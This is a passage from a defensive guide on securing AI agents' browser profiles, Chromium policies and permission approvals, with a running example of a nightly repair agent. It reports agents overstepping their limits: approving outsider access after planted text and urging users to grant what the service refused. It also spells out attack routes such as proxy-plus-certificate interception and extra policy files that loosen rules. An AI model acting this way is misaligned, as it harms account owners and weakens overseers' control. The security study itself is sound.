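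The agent needs to load the tracker login every night but has no reason to save one. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock Agentcore* lists starting a session and saving a profile as separate rights, and an administrator can limit each to particular profiles. The team could divide the rights like this:

- The administrator creates and deletes profiles, which are control-plane operations.
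- A person uses an enrolment role, which can start a session, operate it and save it to the tracker profile.
- The agent's role can start a session from the tracker profile, operate it and stop it.

If the browser's state is saved to the profile at the end of every session, the next session starts from that state, including any changes the agent made. If the agent can only load the profile, every session starts from the same saved state until a person enrols again.

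Saving is done through a request to AWS, not through a web page, so an agent that can only click and type in the browser can't do it directly. An agent with a shell could, if it can read an AWS credential that permits saving. The harness may also save at the end of every session, without any request from the agent. The split covers both cases, provided that the harness uses the agent's role and the agent can't access the enrolment credential.

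A person using the enrolment role could still name the wrong session in a save request and overwrite the clean profile with the agent's session. AWS lets a policy specify the browser as well as the profile, so the administrator can set up a separate browser for enrolment and allow saves only from there. The person should also start each enrolment with an empty browser, because loading the old profile, logging in again and saving the result would keep anything harmful already in it.

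### What a misled agent could leave behind

Suppose a stranger's bug report misleads the agent while it is logged in to the tracker. What remains afterwards depends partly on whether its session ends with a save:

| What the agent does | If the session ends with a save | If the agent can only load |
|---|---|---|
| Logs in to another site | Later sessions start logged in there too | Later sessions start without that login |
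| Switches the tracker to an outsider's account | Later sessions work in the outsider's account | Later sessions start in the company's account |
| Changes a preference kept in local storage | Later sessions use the changed preference | Later sessions use the old preference |
| Logs out of the tracker | Later sessions start logged out | The saved login also stops working if the tracker cancels the session |
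| Gives an outside program access to the tracker account | The access lasts until somebody revokes it | The access lasts until somebody revokes it |

A switched account is probably the hardest of these to notice. Later agents would see a normal-looking tracker and might write details of the company's unfixed bugs into an account that an outsider can read. With load-only access, this could last one session at most.

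The last two rows are the same or nearly the same in both columns because the change is on the website's server, where protecting the saved copy has no effect.

A team can also look for unexpected saves. According to AWS's *BrowserProfileSummary*, each profile's record shows the time, browser and session of the last save. If enrolment was on Monday and the record shows a save from Wednesday night's agent session, somebody should investigate. The record covers only the last save, so the team should check it before enrolling again.

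### H Company's write-back option

H Company's profiles are read-only by default, according to its undated documentation. A session starts from the saved state, and H Company discards any changes when the session ends. The caller can instead set an option that writes the final state back to the profile, replacing everything in it.

The option exists because saved logins go out of date. A website may issue a new secret during a session, and a read-only profile doesn't save it, so agents eventually return to the login page. Writing back after each run keeps the login current without a person's help. It also makes Pₙ₊₁ = Sₙ, which has the consequences shown in the middle column of the table.

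Only one session at a time can write to a profile. If a second session requests write access, it still starts but is read-only. H Company presents this lock as a way to stop concurrent runs from corrupting each other's state. The lock does not stop a misled agent from saving an extra login to the profile if its session holds the lock.

The caller can turn on write-back only when creating the session, so an agent that only works inside a session can't enable it. An agent that can create sessions may be able to, which is another reason to keep session-creating credentials away from the agent.

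Each user also has a default profile, which is less safe because sessions that use it save their state automatically when they end. This is convenient for a person who wants to keep their browser state between sessions, but for the nightly agent the team should choose a named profile and leave write-back off.

H Company's profiles belong to the whole organization, and any of its agents can load them. If the finance department saves a login for its bank, the test-repair agent's sessions can load that too. On AWS, policies can prevent this by naming the profile each role may load. On H Company's service, a cautious organization would keep its most sensitive logins out of profiles. H Company also offers a vault that supplies a secret when the agent fills in a login form, but the agent still ends up logged in.

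### Limiting how much a profile opens, and for how long

A profile should hold one account for one task. If a profile contains logins for the bug tracker, the code host and somebody's email, an agent that needs only bug reports gets access to all three. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) recommends binding session credentials to a particular task, with a defined scope and an expiry date, so that a credential issued for one task doesn't work in another. Ordinary website cookies aren't tied to a task, but using a separate profile for each task roughly approximates the same restriction. Giving the agent its own tracker account also helps, because the team can then remove the agent's rights without affecting the person who enrolled it.

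The website decides how long a login lasts, and AWS can't extend it. NIST distinguishes an overall time limit from an inactivity limit, which activity resets. An agent that visits the tracker every night may keep resetting the inactivity limit, so only the overall limit ensures that the login ends. A cookie also has an expiry date, but NIST says websites mustn't rely on it to enforce these limits, since the browser applies it.

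Load-only profiles take more work when logins expire quickly. If a site ends each login after 30 days and the team has ten profiles, somebody has to log in about 120 times a year. A fixed script could log in instead, using the enrolment role. It would visit only the login page and save the result. Planted text couldn't mislead it, because it wouldn't read bug reports or consult a language model. But the script would need the password, and it can't easily pass a second check that requires a person. For one or two profiles, enrolling by hand is simpler and probably safer.

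When a profile leaks or the task ends, the team has to delete the saved copy and also end the session at the website, by logging out or using the site's option to sign out everywhere. Otherwise, the website will continue to accept the same secret from a running session or an earlier copy.

With single sign-on, the identity provider's session and the tracker's session end independently. If the team ends only the tracker's session, a browser that still holds the provider's cookie may be able to log in to the tracker again without a password. It is therefore best to stop the running browser sessions first, then end the provider's session, then the tracker's, and then delete the profile. NIST warns that access tokens, which let other programs act for the user, can remain valid long after the user's session has ended, so someone has to revoke them separately.

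With device-bound logins, the browser ties a login to the device on which the user logged in, so a copied cookie is much harder to use elsewhere. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) announced in April that Chrome 146 offered them on Windows, with macOS to follow. By the end of May, they were on by default for Google Workspace users on Windows, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). A saved profile also moves a login between machines, so it would probably stop working on sites that require this protection. Those sites would need another way to admit agents.

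### Actions on the logged-in site

A read-only profile limits what the agent can save in the profile, but the agent is still logged in as the user and can do anything the account can do. In the tracker, it could close bug reports, delete attachments or invite new members, and loading a clean profile the next night would not undo any of this.

Some of these actions also give outsiders lasting access. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested this with agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page about a billing export. A two-sentence note on the page claimed that an access review was holding up the export and linked to a screen where an outside program requested access to the account. In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to finish any pending set-up tasks, and the page supplied an outside address where the service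 would send the account's billing events.

Without a defence, the agents approved the access or registered the address in all 73 runs. When a harmless note replaced the planted one, no agent sent such a request in 92 runs. An instruction that only the user's task could authorize new access reduced the failures in the first scenario, but Claude Haiku 4.5 still approved the access in 7 of 10 runs.

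Hossen then moved the check to the service. Before the agent started, the service received a list of the approvals named in the user's task, and it rejected any others. The agents still sent the forbidden request in all 70 attack runs, and the service rejected it every time. The service also accepted the request in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it.

The 100% failure rate is not a good estimate for ordinary websites. Some real services ask the user to log in again before granting access, but Hossen's test server didn't, and the planted note was direct and easy to see. On an earlier version of the pages, the older GPT-5.4 gave the approval in only 4 of 10 runs, and in none when the note was vaguer and in small print. The result for the service's check is more likely to generalize, because the check doesn't depend on how persuasive the note is. But the service has to know that an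 agent is acting and receive the list through a channel that web pages can't alter. A company can arrange this for its own applications, but an outside tracker may not support it.

Users can also undo the protection themselves. In 49 of the 53 runs where the service refused access to the outside program, the agent told the user in its final report to approve the request. A user who trusted the report would grant access by hand.

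The most practical safeguard is to give the agent an account with few rights. If the tracker offers a role that can read and comment but can't connect outside programs, the agent should have that role.

### AC4A: permissions for parts of a page

A website's roles are often too broad for a particular task. A calendar account that can read June's appointments can usually also read July's and delete both. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, March 2026) describes a framework that restricts an agent to parts of a web page or programming interface, even when the account has wider access.

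Each permission combines a resource with an action. The resources form a tree of years, months and days, and permission for a month covers every day in it. The calendar actions are read, create and write, where write includes changing and deleting.

When the agent requests something, AC4A works out which resources the request needs and subtracts those that the user has granted for the same action. It allows the request only if nothing is left. Suppose the user has granted permission to read June 2026, and the agent asks to read June and July:

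{June, July} \ {June} = {July}

AC4A refuses because July remains. It also refuses if the agent asks to create an appointment in June, because the permission to read doesn't cover creating, so all of June remains. The calculation is simple, but each application has to supply the rules for subtracting its resources and for working out what a request needs.

For web pages, AC4A uses a configuration file that links parts of a page to resources and actions. It hides the parts the agent has no permission for before the agent sees the page, and checks again whenever the page or the permissions change. In the tracker, it could leave the bug reports visible and hide the button that connects outside programs.

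Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A with agents built on GPT-5.4-mini. In a small game, an agent with permission to read could see past games but not delete them. In a larger demonstration, the agent's task was to book a flight using Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. It could see the calendar for June but not July, and it couldn't add an appointment. It could search for flights but couldn't book one until the user granted permission for that flight, and it then needed another permission to read the credit card. The same permissions worked whether agents used the browser or called the programming interfaces.

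These demonstrations show that the design works on real websites, but Sharma and Grossman give no error rates and didn't test it against planted text. They consider its main practical weakness to be the configuration files, which somebody has to write for each site and update when the site changes. Any part of a page that the file doesn't mention remains visible and usable, because most of a page is harmless and listing everything would be impractical. AC4A therefore leaves the tracker's button for connecting outside programs usable if nobody has listed it. Hossen's check has the opposite default, since the service rejects any approval that the task didn't name.

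Permissions in AC4A also last until somebody removes them. A user who lets the agent change one appointment on a day also lets it delete the others on that day, then or later. In one optional mode, a language model grants whatever permissions the agent lacks and the agent tries again. Sharma and Grossman say this mode isn't secure, and it violates the condition on A(t).

A website can enforce similar limits on its own server. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026) describes a design that lets users decide which data each of their agents may see. In tests, the site gave a less trusted agent an email address but withheld a phone number, and automatically ended the agent's session when its time ran out. Such limits apply whichever browser the agent uses, but they need the website owner's cooperation. AC4A works without that cooperation, and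 Sharma and Grossman wrote their configuration for Outlook without Microsoft's help.

With either design, somebody has to decide what the agent may do. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that a phone app has a developer who can write its access policy, whereas an agent has only a user who types a request and may know little about security. The nightly repairs hardly change, so the team can write the permissions once and review them. Permissions are much harder to write for a general assistant that receives a different request every few minutes, so a separate account with few rights is the more realistic protection.

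## Browser settings, extensions and administrator policies

Giving the nightly agent its own tracker account limits what it can do on one website. The browser's settings determine which other websites the agent can open, which extensions run alongside its pages, and who can read its traffic. Like the approvals file in the running example, these settings protect the team only if the agent can't change them.

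### What each setting controls

| Setting | What it controls | What a harmful change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted sites | Which addresses the browser will open | Let the agent visit sites the team had ruled out |
| Extensions | Which add-on programs run in the browser | Let an outsider's program read or alter pages where the agent is logged in |
| Proxy | Which server the browser's traffic passes through | Send traffic to an outsider, or past the company's own filter |
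| Trusted certificates | Which authorities the browser trusts to confirm a website's identity | Help an outsider impersonate websites |
| Password storage | Whether the browser saves passwords and fills them in | Give the agent logins its task doesn't need |
| Site permissions | Whether a website may use the camera, location, clipboard and so on | Give a website data from the machine |
| Remote debugging | Whether other programs can control the browser | Let another program act through the agent's logins |

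Permitting another site gives the agent new actions, so it enlarges A(t). A new proxy may let an outsider watch the agent's traffic without giving the agent any new actions. The condition on A(t) doesn't cover that change, just as it didn't cover a changed API address, so the team has to protect these settings even when changing them gives the agent no new permission.

Changing the proxy and certificate settings together is more dangerous than changing either alone. When the browser opens the tracker, it receives a certificate, a signed statement linking the tracker's name to an encryption key. The browser accepts the certificate if it trusts the authority that signed it. A proxy between the two can normally see which site the browser contacts but can't read the encrypted pages. If the browser also trusts an authority that the proxy's owner controls, the proxy can present its own certificate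 in the tracker's name, decrypt the pages and pass them on. It can then read everything the agent sends and receives, including the login cookie.

Many companies deliberately use proxies to inspect their own traffic. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds support for Chrome policies and custom root CA* (2026) gives these proxies as one reason for letting customers add certificates to its hosted browser, and gives internal sites, which often use certificates that the company signed itself, as the other. An administrator therefore can't simply forbid extra certificates, and has to control who chooses them.

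A list of permitted sites also reduces the agent's exposure to prompt injection, but doesn't eliminate it. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls indirect prompt injection the primary new threat to browsers with agents. It can come from malicious sites, outside content embedded in a page, or user-written text such as reviews. A list can keep the nightly agent away from malicious sites, but it has to include the tracker, where injected instructions can still reach the agent through bug reports written by strangers.

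### Managed and recommended policies

Chromium is the open-source browser that Chrome, Edge and several others are based on. Administrators can set its options through managed policies, which are mandatory, or recommended policies, which set defaults that the user can change.

For each setting, the browser ordinarily uses the administrator's managed value if there is one, then the user's own choice, then the administrator's recommended value, and finally the built-in default. Suppose an administrator recommends that password storage be off. The browser starts with it off, but an agent that can open the settings page can turn it on, because the change counts as the user's own choice and overrides the recommendation. A recommended policy therefore offers no protection from the agent. If the administrator makes the same policy managed, the browser locks the setting.

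According to Chromium's *Linux Quick Start*, Chromium on Linux reads policies from files in `/etc/chromium/policies`, and Chrome reads them from files in `/etc/opt/chrome/policies`. Each folder has subfolders called `managed` and `recommended`. Chromium's *Enterprise policies* explains that Windows keeps policies in its registry and macOS in its preferences system.

The policy folder matters for agents because they often use a different browser build from the one people use. Chrome for Testing, a build for automated work, has its own policy folder, and Ubuntu's Chromium package uses yet another. A policy the administrator wrote for Chrome may therefore have no effect on Chromium on the same machine. The administrator should open `chrome://policy` in the browser the agent uses to see which policies are in effect.

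Chromium's guide says that a new policy file takes effect the next time the browser starts. After tightening a policy, the administrator should therefore restart any browser that an agent has left open. The delay can also hide tampering, because if an agent loosens a policy in the file, the change may not take effect until the next start, when it applies to whoever is using the browser.

An administrator can split policies across several files, and the browser reads them all. If two files set the same policy, Chromium doesn't define which value applies. An agent that can't edit the administrator's file might therefore still change a policy's value by adding another file, so the folder needs protection as well as the files in it. Google's *Chrome Browser quick start (Linux)* tells administrators to make sure that only they can write to the managed folder.

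Companies can also set policies from Google's online Admin console. Google's *Set Chrome policies for users or browsers* distinguishes two kinds. Policies for user accounts apply when someone signs in to Chrome with a company account, but not when they use a personal one. Policies for enrolled browsers apply on any computer where the company has registered the browser, even if nobody signs in. The nightly agent's browser has a login for the tracker but probably isn't signed in to Chrome itself, so only policies for enrolled browsers would cover it. Policy changes usually take effect within minutes but can take up to 24 hours to reach everyone.

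### Policies in Amazon's hosted browser

Since 25 March 2026, AWS customers have been able to apply more than 100 Chrome policies to AgentCore's hosted browser. AWS suggests using them to restrict an agent to particular web addresses, or to turn off downloads and the password manager for data-entry work.

AWS's *Using browser enterprise policies* explains how to set up these policies. The administrator first writes them in a file. For the nightly agent, the file might allow only the tracker and the company's login page, and turn off password storage. The administrator then uploads the file to S3, Amazon's file storage, and creates a custom browser with the file listed as a managed policy. AWS puts the policies in Chromium's managed folder for every session of that browser, and says nobody can override them.

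Whoever starts a session can add recommended policies. These apply only to that session, so the caller has to send them again each time. AWS also provides a ready-made default browser. It can have only recommended policies, because customers can attach managed policies only when they create a browser.

AWS reads a policy file when it receives the request that names the file. If someone deletes the list of permitted sites from the file in S3 after a browser is created, that browser keeps the original rules. An agent that can write to the file can't loosen the rules of the browser it is using, but its edit would apply to the next browser created from the file. The file should therefore go through the same review as an environment definition.

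This rule also makes tightening a policy slower. AWS lists rights to create and delete a custom browser but none to update one. To block another site, the administrator has to create a new browser from the corrected file, then change the agent's role to name that browser. Sessions already running in the old browser presumably keep the old rules. Sessions last one hour by default and eight hours at most, according to AWS's *StartBrowserSession*. After an incident, someone should stop the running sessions instead of waiting for them to end.

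### A role that can start only one browser

A managed browser achieves little if the agent can choose a different one. Let S(b) be the set of sites that browser b can open, and let B be the set of browsers that the agent's role may start. The agent can then open

⋃ S(b), for all b in B.

The agent can reach only the tracker and the login page if B contains just the managed browser, but it can reach every site the network allows if B also contains the unrestricted default browser.

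| What the agent's role may do | Browsers available to the agent | Does the managed policy bind the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Start one named, managed browser | That browser | Yes |
| Also start the default browser | That browser and one without managed policies | Only if the agent picks the managed browser |
| Also create browsers and start any of them | Any browser the agent cares to define | Only if the agent picks the managed browser |

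AWS's permission system supports the role in the first row. An administrator can limit the right to start sessions to a particular custom browser, and the default browser is a separate type of resource with its own identifier. AWS's reference marks both types as required for this right, which, taken literally, means a role needs access to one browser of each type. A session uses only one browser, so this is probably a quirk of AWS's table. The team should still test the role by starting the managed browser and then confirming that AWS refuses a request for the default one.

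An administrator can't limit the right to create browsers by identifier, because a browser has no identifier until it exists. AWS does let an administrator limit creation by network, through the private subnets and security groups that a new browser joins. If an agent has to create browsers, the team could require them to join a network whose firewall permits only approved hosts. The agent could still create a browser without policies, but that browser would be behind the firewall.

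The sample role in AWS's *Resource and session management*, a page from AgentCore's preview period, resembles the last row of the table. A single statement grants the rights to create, delete and start every browser that matches its pattern. The sample also uses an older identifier format; AWS's later reference puts customers' own browsers under `browser-custom/` instead of `browser/`. A team that copies the old format and fills in its browser's name may get a role that can't start anything. That failure is safe, but the quickest fix is to replace the name with a wildcard, which makes the role cover every browser.

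AWS's reference lists no resource for the permission to connect to a running session and control it, so an administrator can't limit this permission to one browser. The nightly agent's role might therefore be able to take over a session that a colleague started in an unrestricted browser. Keeping unrestricted browsers in a separate AWS account would prevent this.

### Options chosen at the start of a session

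A caller whose role permits only one browser can still configure the session. The request that starts a session can include up to 10 extensions and 200 certificates. It can also set a proxy, list domains that bypass the proxy, and load a saved profile. An administrator can limit which profiles a role may load, but AWS lists no conditions for extensions, certificates or proxies. An agent with such a role that makes this request itself could therefore add a proxy and the certificate that lets the proxy read its traffic.

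The managed policy may prevent some of this, because Chromium has policies that restrict extensions and lock the proxy settings. But an extension that AWS loads at the start of a session may not count as user-installed, so the team should test the policy with such an extension before relying on it.

Keeping the request away from the agent is simpler. As with Google's API key, a small service can hold the credential, start every session with the same options and give the agent only the tools for using the browser. The agent's commands don't need access to the managed policy file either, because AWS has already read it.

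The same file can stop the browser from saving passwords, as AWS's example does. The policy may not remove passwords already stored in a profile or extension that somebody loads, so the agent's browser should start without any.

### What a browser policy doesn't cover

A browser policy restricts only the browser that loads it. Suppose the team's policy stops the nightly agent's browser from opening the public package registry, but the agent also has a shell. Chromium's policies don't apply to a download command run in the shell, so the command will fetch the package if the network allows it. The harness's check on the editing tool had the same weakness.

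Network rules outside both programs close this gap. A sandbox's allowlist or a firewall applies to both the shell and the browser if all their traffic passes through it. With AgentCore, the agent controls the browser over a network connection, so the agent's shell may run on a different machine and may need its own rules.

The browser policy is still useful alongside a firewall because a firewall can't turn off password storage or block an extension. A firewall can usually identify the host the browser contacts, but not the page it opens there.

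If the shell and the browser share a disk, the policy's protection also depends on file permissions, as it does for a coding agent's managed file. An ordinary account on a laptop normally can't change the policy folder, but agents in containers often run as root, which usually can. The policy folder then gives no more protection than a file in the workspace, and any edit the agent makes takes effect when the browser next starts. An administrator can check this by trying to create a harmless file in the folder from the agent's account. If that works, the agent needs an account with fewer rights, or the browser needs to run somewhere the agent's commands can't reach.

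The same test is worth running on any other browser on the machine. A second Chromium build may look for policies in a different folder that is empty, and non-Chromium browsers ignore Chromium's policy folders. Removing browsers the agent doesn't need is easier than writing policies for each one.

An agent may have permission to change policies for a whole company. SiliconANGLE reports that Google has released a tool server that connects agents to the management interfaces of Chrome Enterprise. IT staff can ask an agent in plain language to review security events or add safeguards. This could save them a lot of repetitive work, but it gives the agent access to the control plane for every browser the company manages. If the agent also reads bug reports or web pages, text planted in them could lead it to loosen a policy without touching any file. An agent that only investigates events should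 have a credential that can read policies but not change them.

### Agents in a person's own browser

On a personal computer, the agent often works in its user's everyday browser, with all the user's logins. Some agents are part of the browser and others are extensions. Their makers have only partly documented whether each one can open the browser's settings pages, install extensions or change site permissions.

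OpenAI gave the clearest account of an agent's limits for Atlas, a browser it launched in October 2025. *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* stated that the agent couldn't install extensions, download files, run code in the browser, or reach other apps and files on the computer. Users could also run it logged out, so that it didn't use their existing cookies. Atlas no longer exists. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI had set its closure for 9 August and moved its agent features into the ChatGPT desktop app.

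OpenAI also offers an extension for Chrome and other Chromium browsers, which it expanded on 15 October 2026. International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reports that ChatGPT's Work mode can now control tabs, send messages, fill in forms and download files. At least one of Atlas's restrictions therefore doesn't apply to the extension, and the others may not either.

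*ChatGPT ya puede controlar tus pestañas de Chrome* (2026), an article on the Spanish news site OKDIARIO, summarizes OpenAI's guide to the ChatGPT extension for Chrome. The extension can read and change data on every website, read the browsing history, and manage downloads, bookmarks and tab groups. ChatGPT asks before it uses a new site, and the user can allow the site once, allow it permanently, allow all sites, or refuse.

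That question comes from ChatGPT. Chrome has already given the extension access to every site, so the site-by-site limit is a rule in OpenAI's software, and a user can remove it by allowing all sites. OKDIARIO's summary doesn't list changing Chrome's settings or installing other extensions among the permissions, but it doesn't rule them out. Users set up the extension in the desktop app's computer-use settings. Any agent that can operate the desktop could, in principle, open a settings page the way a person does, unless its maker blocks that.

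Chrome has a built-in agent, Gemini, whose auto browse feature carries out tasks in the user's tabs and, with the user's permission, can sign in to websites using Google's password manager. The May 2026 version of Google's document *Gemini in Chrome* doesn't say whether auto browse can open settings pages, install extensions or change site permissions. Google says that a separate model, isolated from untrusted content, vets the agent's actions, and that Chrome limits which sites the agent can interact with. The site limit is more dependable because it doesn't rely on a model's judgement.

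### What administrators can switch off

A company can turn off Gemini in Chrome entirely. It can also control auto browse with a separate policy and with lists of addresses where Gemini may or may not act. With these lists, the company can stop Gemini from acting on its payroll site while still letting employees open it. An ordinary list of blocked sites would keep employees out too, because the browser applies it to both the employee and the agent.

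The lists cover only Google's agent, so they don't restrict a ChatGPT extension in the same browser. To restrict that extension, the company needs Chromium's extension policies, which can block particular extensions or allow only those on a list. Allowing only reviewed extensions is safer because it blocks all others by default.

Google has published conflicting information about who can use auto browse. The May guide says it isn't available on company-managed accounts, while a Google Cloud announcement says eligible Workspace users in the United States can use it. The difference may only reflect a gradual release. A company that doesn't want the feature should set the policy now, because the feature could otherwise reach its employees before anyone has made a decision.

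These controls can vary considerably between browsers based on the same code. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*, administrators could turn off the agent in Atlas, and the browser officially supported seven managed settings, including those for extensions, remote debugging and password storage. But OpenAI offered no Atlas-specific lists of permitted or blocked sites, and advised companies not to use the browser with confidential data. An administrator who moves to a new AI browser should check each policy again, even if it worked in Chrome.

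If the documentation is unclear about what an agent can do, it is best to assume that the agent can open the settings page, and to lock important settings with managed policies. Neither the user nor the agent can then change those settings from that page. This also works on a personal computer. On Linux, the owner can create the policy file with administrator rights and run the browser without them, much as a solo developer can set up a managed file for a coding agent.

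The owner then has to edit the file before adding an extension or changing the proxy, but this is a small inconvenience because most people rarely change these settings. Locking the list of permitted sites would be far more annoying in a browser that somebody uses all day, so it is more practical to give the agent a separate browser with a short list of sites, no extensions, and none of the owner's personal logins.

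## Approving, recording and undoing changes to an environment

A coding agent's environment needs changes far more often than a browser's proxy settings do. The failing test in the running example needs a package that isn't installed, and other tasks may need a newer compiler, a repaired settings file or a note about how the project's tests work. If the agent can't make these changes itself, it has to stop until someone else does.

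There are good reasons to let agents adapt their environments. An agent that has just read an error message often knows better than a developer who looks at the problem hours later which package is missing. Strict limits can also make people less safe, because people remove them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 41 of them, a sandbox poorly suited to the work was among the causes. Sandboxes blocked test suites and builds, harnesses offered to rerun the commands without protection, and some users turned the sandbox off after repeated offers. A total ban on changes would probably have a similar effect.

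But the same reports include an agent that corrupted a settings file while installing a tool server and then deleted the file, losing every server's configuration and access tokens. Changes like this need some control, and a team can choose from four methods, which differ in who decides and what that person sees.

### A proposal that a person merges

The agent writes the change on a separate branch, and a reviewer decides whether to merge it, as with GitLab's project file. The reviewer sees the exact lines that will change, and the repository records who approved them. For the missing package, the proposal might add one line to a set-up script.

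People seem to examine plans more critically than permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its permission requests. Users presumably rejected some of those plans because they were poorly designed, so the gap probably overstates the difference in attention to security.

The reviewer sees the package's name but not what it does. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which developers found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes relied on passing tests as evidence that it was correct. A passing test is poor evidence here because a malicious package could also make it pass.

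The main drawback is delay, since an agent that runs at night has to leave the repair unfinished until morning. This route therefore suits lasting changes that affect several people.

### Approval of one action

The harness can instead ask the user before running a command. The user decides within seconds, usually from the command's text, which may reveal very little about what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that cleans and rebuilds a project. It deletes only old build output in one workspace, but in another, where the user would see the same prompt, the project's build file makes it delete the source code and its history.

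A refusal can be ambiguous too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another way to finish the task after a refusal. This helps if the user objected only to the method, but feels like overreach if the user objected to the purpose. A developer who doesn't want a package installed at all should say so, and add a deny rule if the limit is important. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier treats such statements as limits, but Anthropic warns that a limit stated this way can be lost when the harness shortens a long conversation.

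Sometimes nobody is there to answer an approval prompt. In auto and bypass modes, Claude Code's terminal has, since version 2.1.281, put a two-minute limit on prompts about deleting critical folders. If the user doesn't respond in time, Claude Code refuses the deletion and the agent continues with other work.

### Approval fatigue

Permission prompts become less effective as people answer more of them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of this effect, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

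A controlled study in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

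Anthropic published these results to support making that classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, so developers on real projects may be more careful. But low stakes don't easily explain the drop during a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

Reducing the number of prompts doesn't always help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved every action separately. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

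The group with standing rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. These participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show which feature made people more permissive. But it suggests that "ask" is a weak rule for something as consequential as an agent's edit to its own permissions.

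### Why an approval should cover only one action

Many approval prompts offer to remember the answer. Let A(t) be the set of actions the agent may take without asking at time t. If the developer approves action *a* once, the agent carries it out and A(t+1) = A(t), because the next such action will need consent again. If the developer chooses "don't ask again", A(t+1) = A(t) ∪ R, where R contains every action that matches the saved rule. The developer has then agreed to all of R after examining only *a*.

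Suppose the developer approves the missing package and lets the harness apply that approval to all later installations. The next day, a planted bug report recommends a different package, and the agent installs it without asking. The developer agreed because a particular test needed the first package, and that reason doesn't apply to the second.

Broad rules like this are common. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules allowed every command, or a whole script interpreter, which is nearly as permissive.

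*Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure, and shouldn't count as evidence that the user wants the same decision in future. This supports NVIDIA's advice that each approval should apply only once. Single-use approvals cause more prompts, and therefore more fatigue, but it is better to reduce the number of actions that need approval than to make each approval broader. For example, the usual packages can be installed from a reviewed script.

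### Elevation that expires

When a job involves dozens of related changes, such as upgrading a compiler and everything that depends on it, a person can grant the agent wider rights for an hour or for one task. The person then knows the scope and duration of the grant, but not which commands the agent will run.

Hegelich and colleagues include such grants in their harness design, ActiveSecHarness. An agent with extra rights holds a signed token that sets the scope and expiry time of those rights. The design also includes decoy credential files. If an agent touches one, the harness cancels that agent's token and all related tokens.

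Claude Code's auto mode grants network access for much shorter periods. As of November 2026, sandboxed commands have no network access by default. The agent names the hosts that a command needs, and approval gives only that command access to those hosts.

When the token expires, the agent loses the extra rights, but the changes it made with them remain. If the agent could write to a file in C, the set of files that determine what it may do, it could give itself a permission that outlasts the token. The grant in the example should therefore allow installations but keep the approvals file read-only, even for the package's own installation scripts.

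### Free change in an environment that is then discarded

In a disposable environment, the agent can install anything without anyone reviewing each change, and a person decides at the end what to copy out. If they copy only the repaired date function and a line declaring the new package, an altered approvals file is deleted with the rest of the environment. This approach fails if something harmful leaves the environment earlier, such as a secret sent to a website, or if the person copies out more than they have checked.

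Zhong and colleagues' file system, YoloFS, offers something similar on the user's own machine. It stores an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them, and takes snapshots that the agent can restore. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent thought the changes served the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the success rate matched the 99% baseline, with fewer interruptions. Eleven tasks is a very small sample, though, and users might skim a long list of changes just as they skim prompts.

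### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode leaves many of these decisions to the classifier. Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 gives the order of checks. The user's permission rules normally come first, except that auto mode sets aside allow rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run. Most reads and ordinary edits in the workspace then go ahead. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the classifier.

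Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a two-stage classifier. The first stage is a quick yes-or-no filter that errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the model examines the action again with step-by-step reasoning. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for its own request. By default, the classifier blocks an agent from changing its own permissions or disabling logs. It allows the agent to install packages that the project already declares.

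When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to finish the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user.

In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented, for instance by treating approval of an earlier action as approval of a similar one. As of November, a user approving an action in conversation must name what makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers only that action.

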